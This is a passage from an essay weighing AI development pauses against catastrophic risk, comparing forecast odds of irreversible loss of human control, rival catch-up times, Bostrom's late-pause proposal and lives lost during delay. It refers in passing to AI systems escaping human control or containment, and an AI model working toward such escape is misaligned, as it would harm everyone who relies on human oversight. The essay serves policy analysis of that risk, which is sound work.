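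A pause can also increase the risk. One option listed by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is to pause AI improvement and use all computing power to serve customers, with none for safety research. Gan points out that a pause only postpones the step hazard, while the state hazard of the existing models continues. In Gan's scenario, development at full speed has a 75 percent chance of ending in an irreversible loss of human control. If the existing models added a hazard of 1 percent a month, a year's pause without safety research would raise that to about 78 percent. But if a laboratory uses all its computing power for safety research before resuming development, and the research is productive enough, the risk falls to 8 percent with no more than a year's delay. The starting figures are the forecasters' judgments, so the comparison is more useful than the exact percentages.

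Pauses that depend on rivals also become more fragile with time. In the main scenario of *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), racing has an 80 percent chance of causing a global catastrophe, and a two-year pause that everyone observes reduces this to 6.7 percent. But during those two years, the time a rival would need to catch up shrinks from 12 months to less than 6, which leaves the leader less room for error if the agreement breaks down.

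Bostrom would put the pause late, after a company has built a system capable of superintelligence but before it deploys the system widely. Researchers could then study the system itself. In one of his scenarios, a pause of 1.3 years at that stage cuts a 20 percent risk roughly in half. This is a good plan if the company can still stop and the system stays contained during the study. If the irreversible step comes during training or testing, the pause would start too late, and an early pause would have been better even though it achieves less.

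### Deaths during the delay

Someone who dies of cancer a month before superintelligence could have cured it has also suffered an irreversible loss. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* makes this point and argues that we can reliably predict only short-term consequences, so we should be very reluctant to impose "massive, concrete harms" on living people for speculative benefits in the far future.

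But extinction would be a massive, concrete harm to living people too. A two-year delay would cost at most 124 million lives, assuming that superintelligence would have saved everyone who died. In the worked example, it would also lower the risk of extinction by 4.75 percentage points, which is worth about 390 million expected lives:

0.0475 × 8.2 billion ≈ 390 million

Nobody needs to forecast the far future to make this comparison, although it does depend on safety research making the assumed progress.

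Another reply is that humanity survives the deaths that happen during a delay. Mogensen observes in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that billions of people will die even if humanity never goes extinct, many of them horribly and too soon. The main difference from extinction seems to be that other people will outlive them. The survivors can continue the research, and they can end the pause if they decide it was a mistake. This is no comfort to the person with cancer, and it won't persuade anyone who gives no weight to what happens after the present generation.

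Bostrom's worry that a pause could become permanent somewhat weakens the reply that a pause can be undone. A government powerful enough to enforce a worldwide ban might be hard to remove, and a world without superintelligence might destroy itself in some other way. Still, if a ban lasted too long, people would be alive to recognize the mistake and argue for lifting it, which they could not do after a launch that killed everyone.
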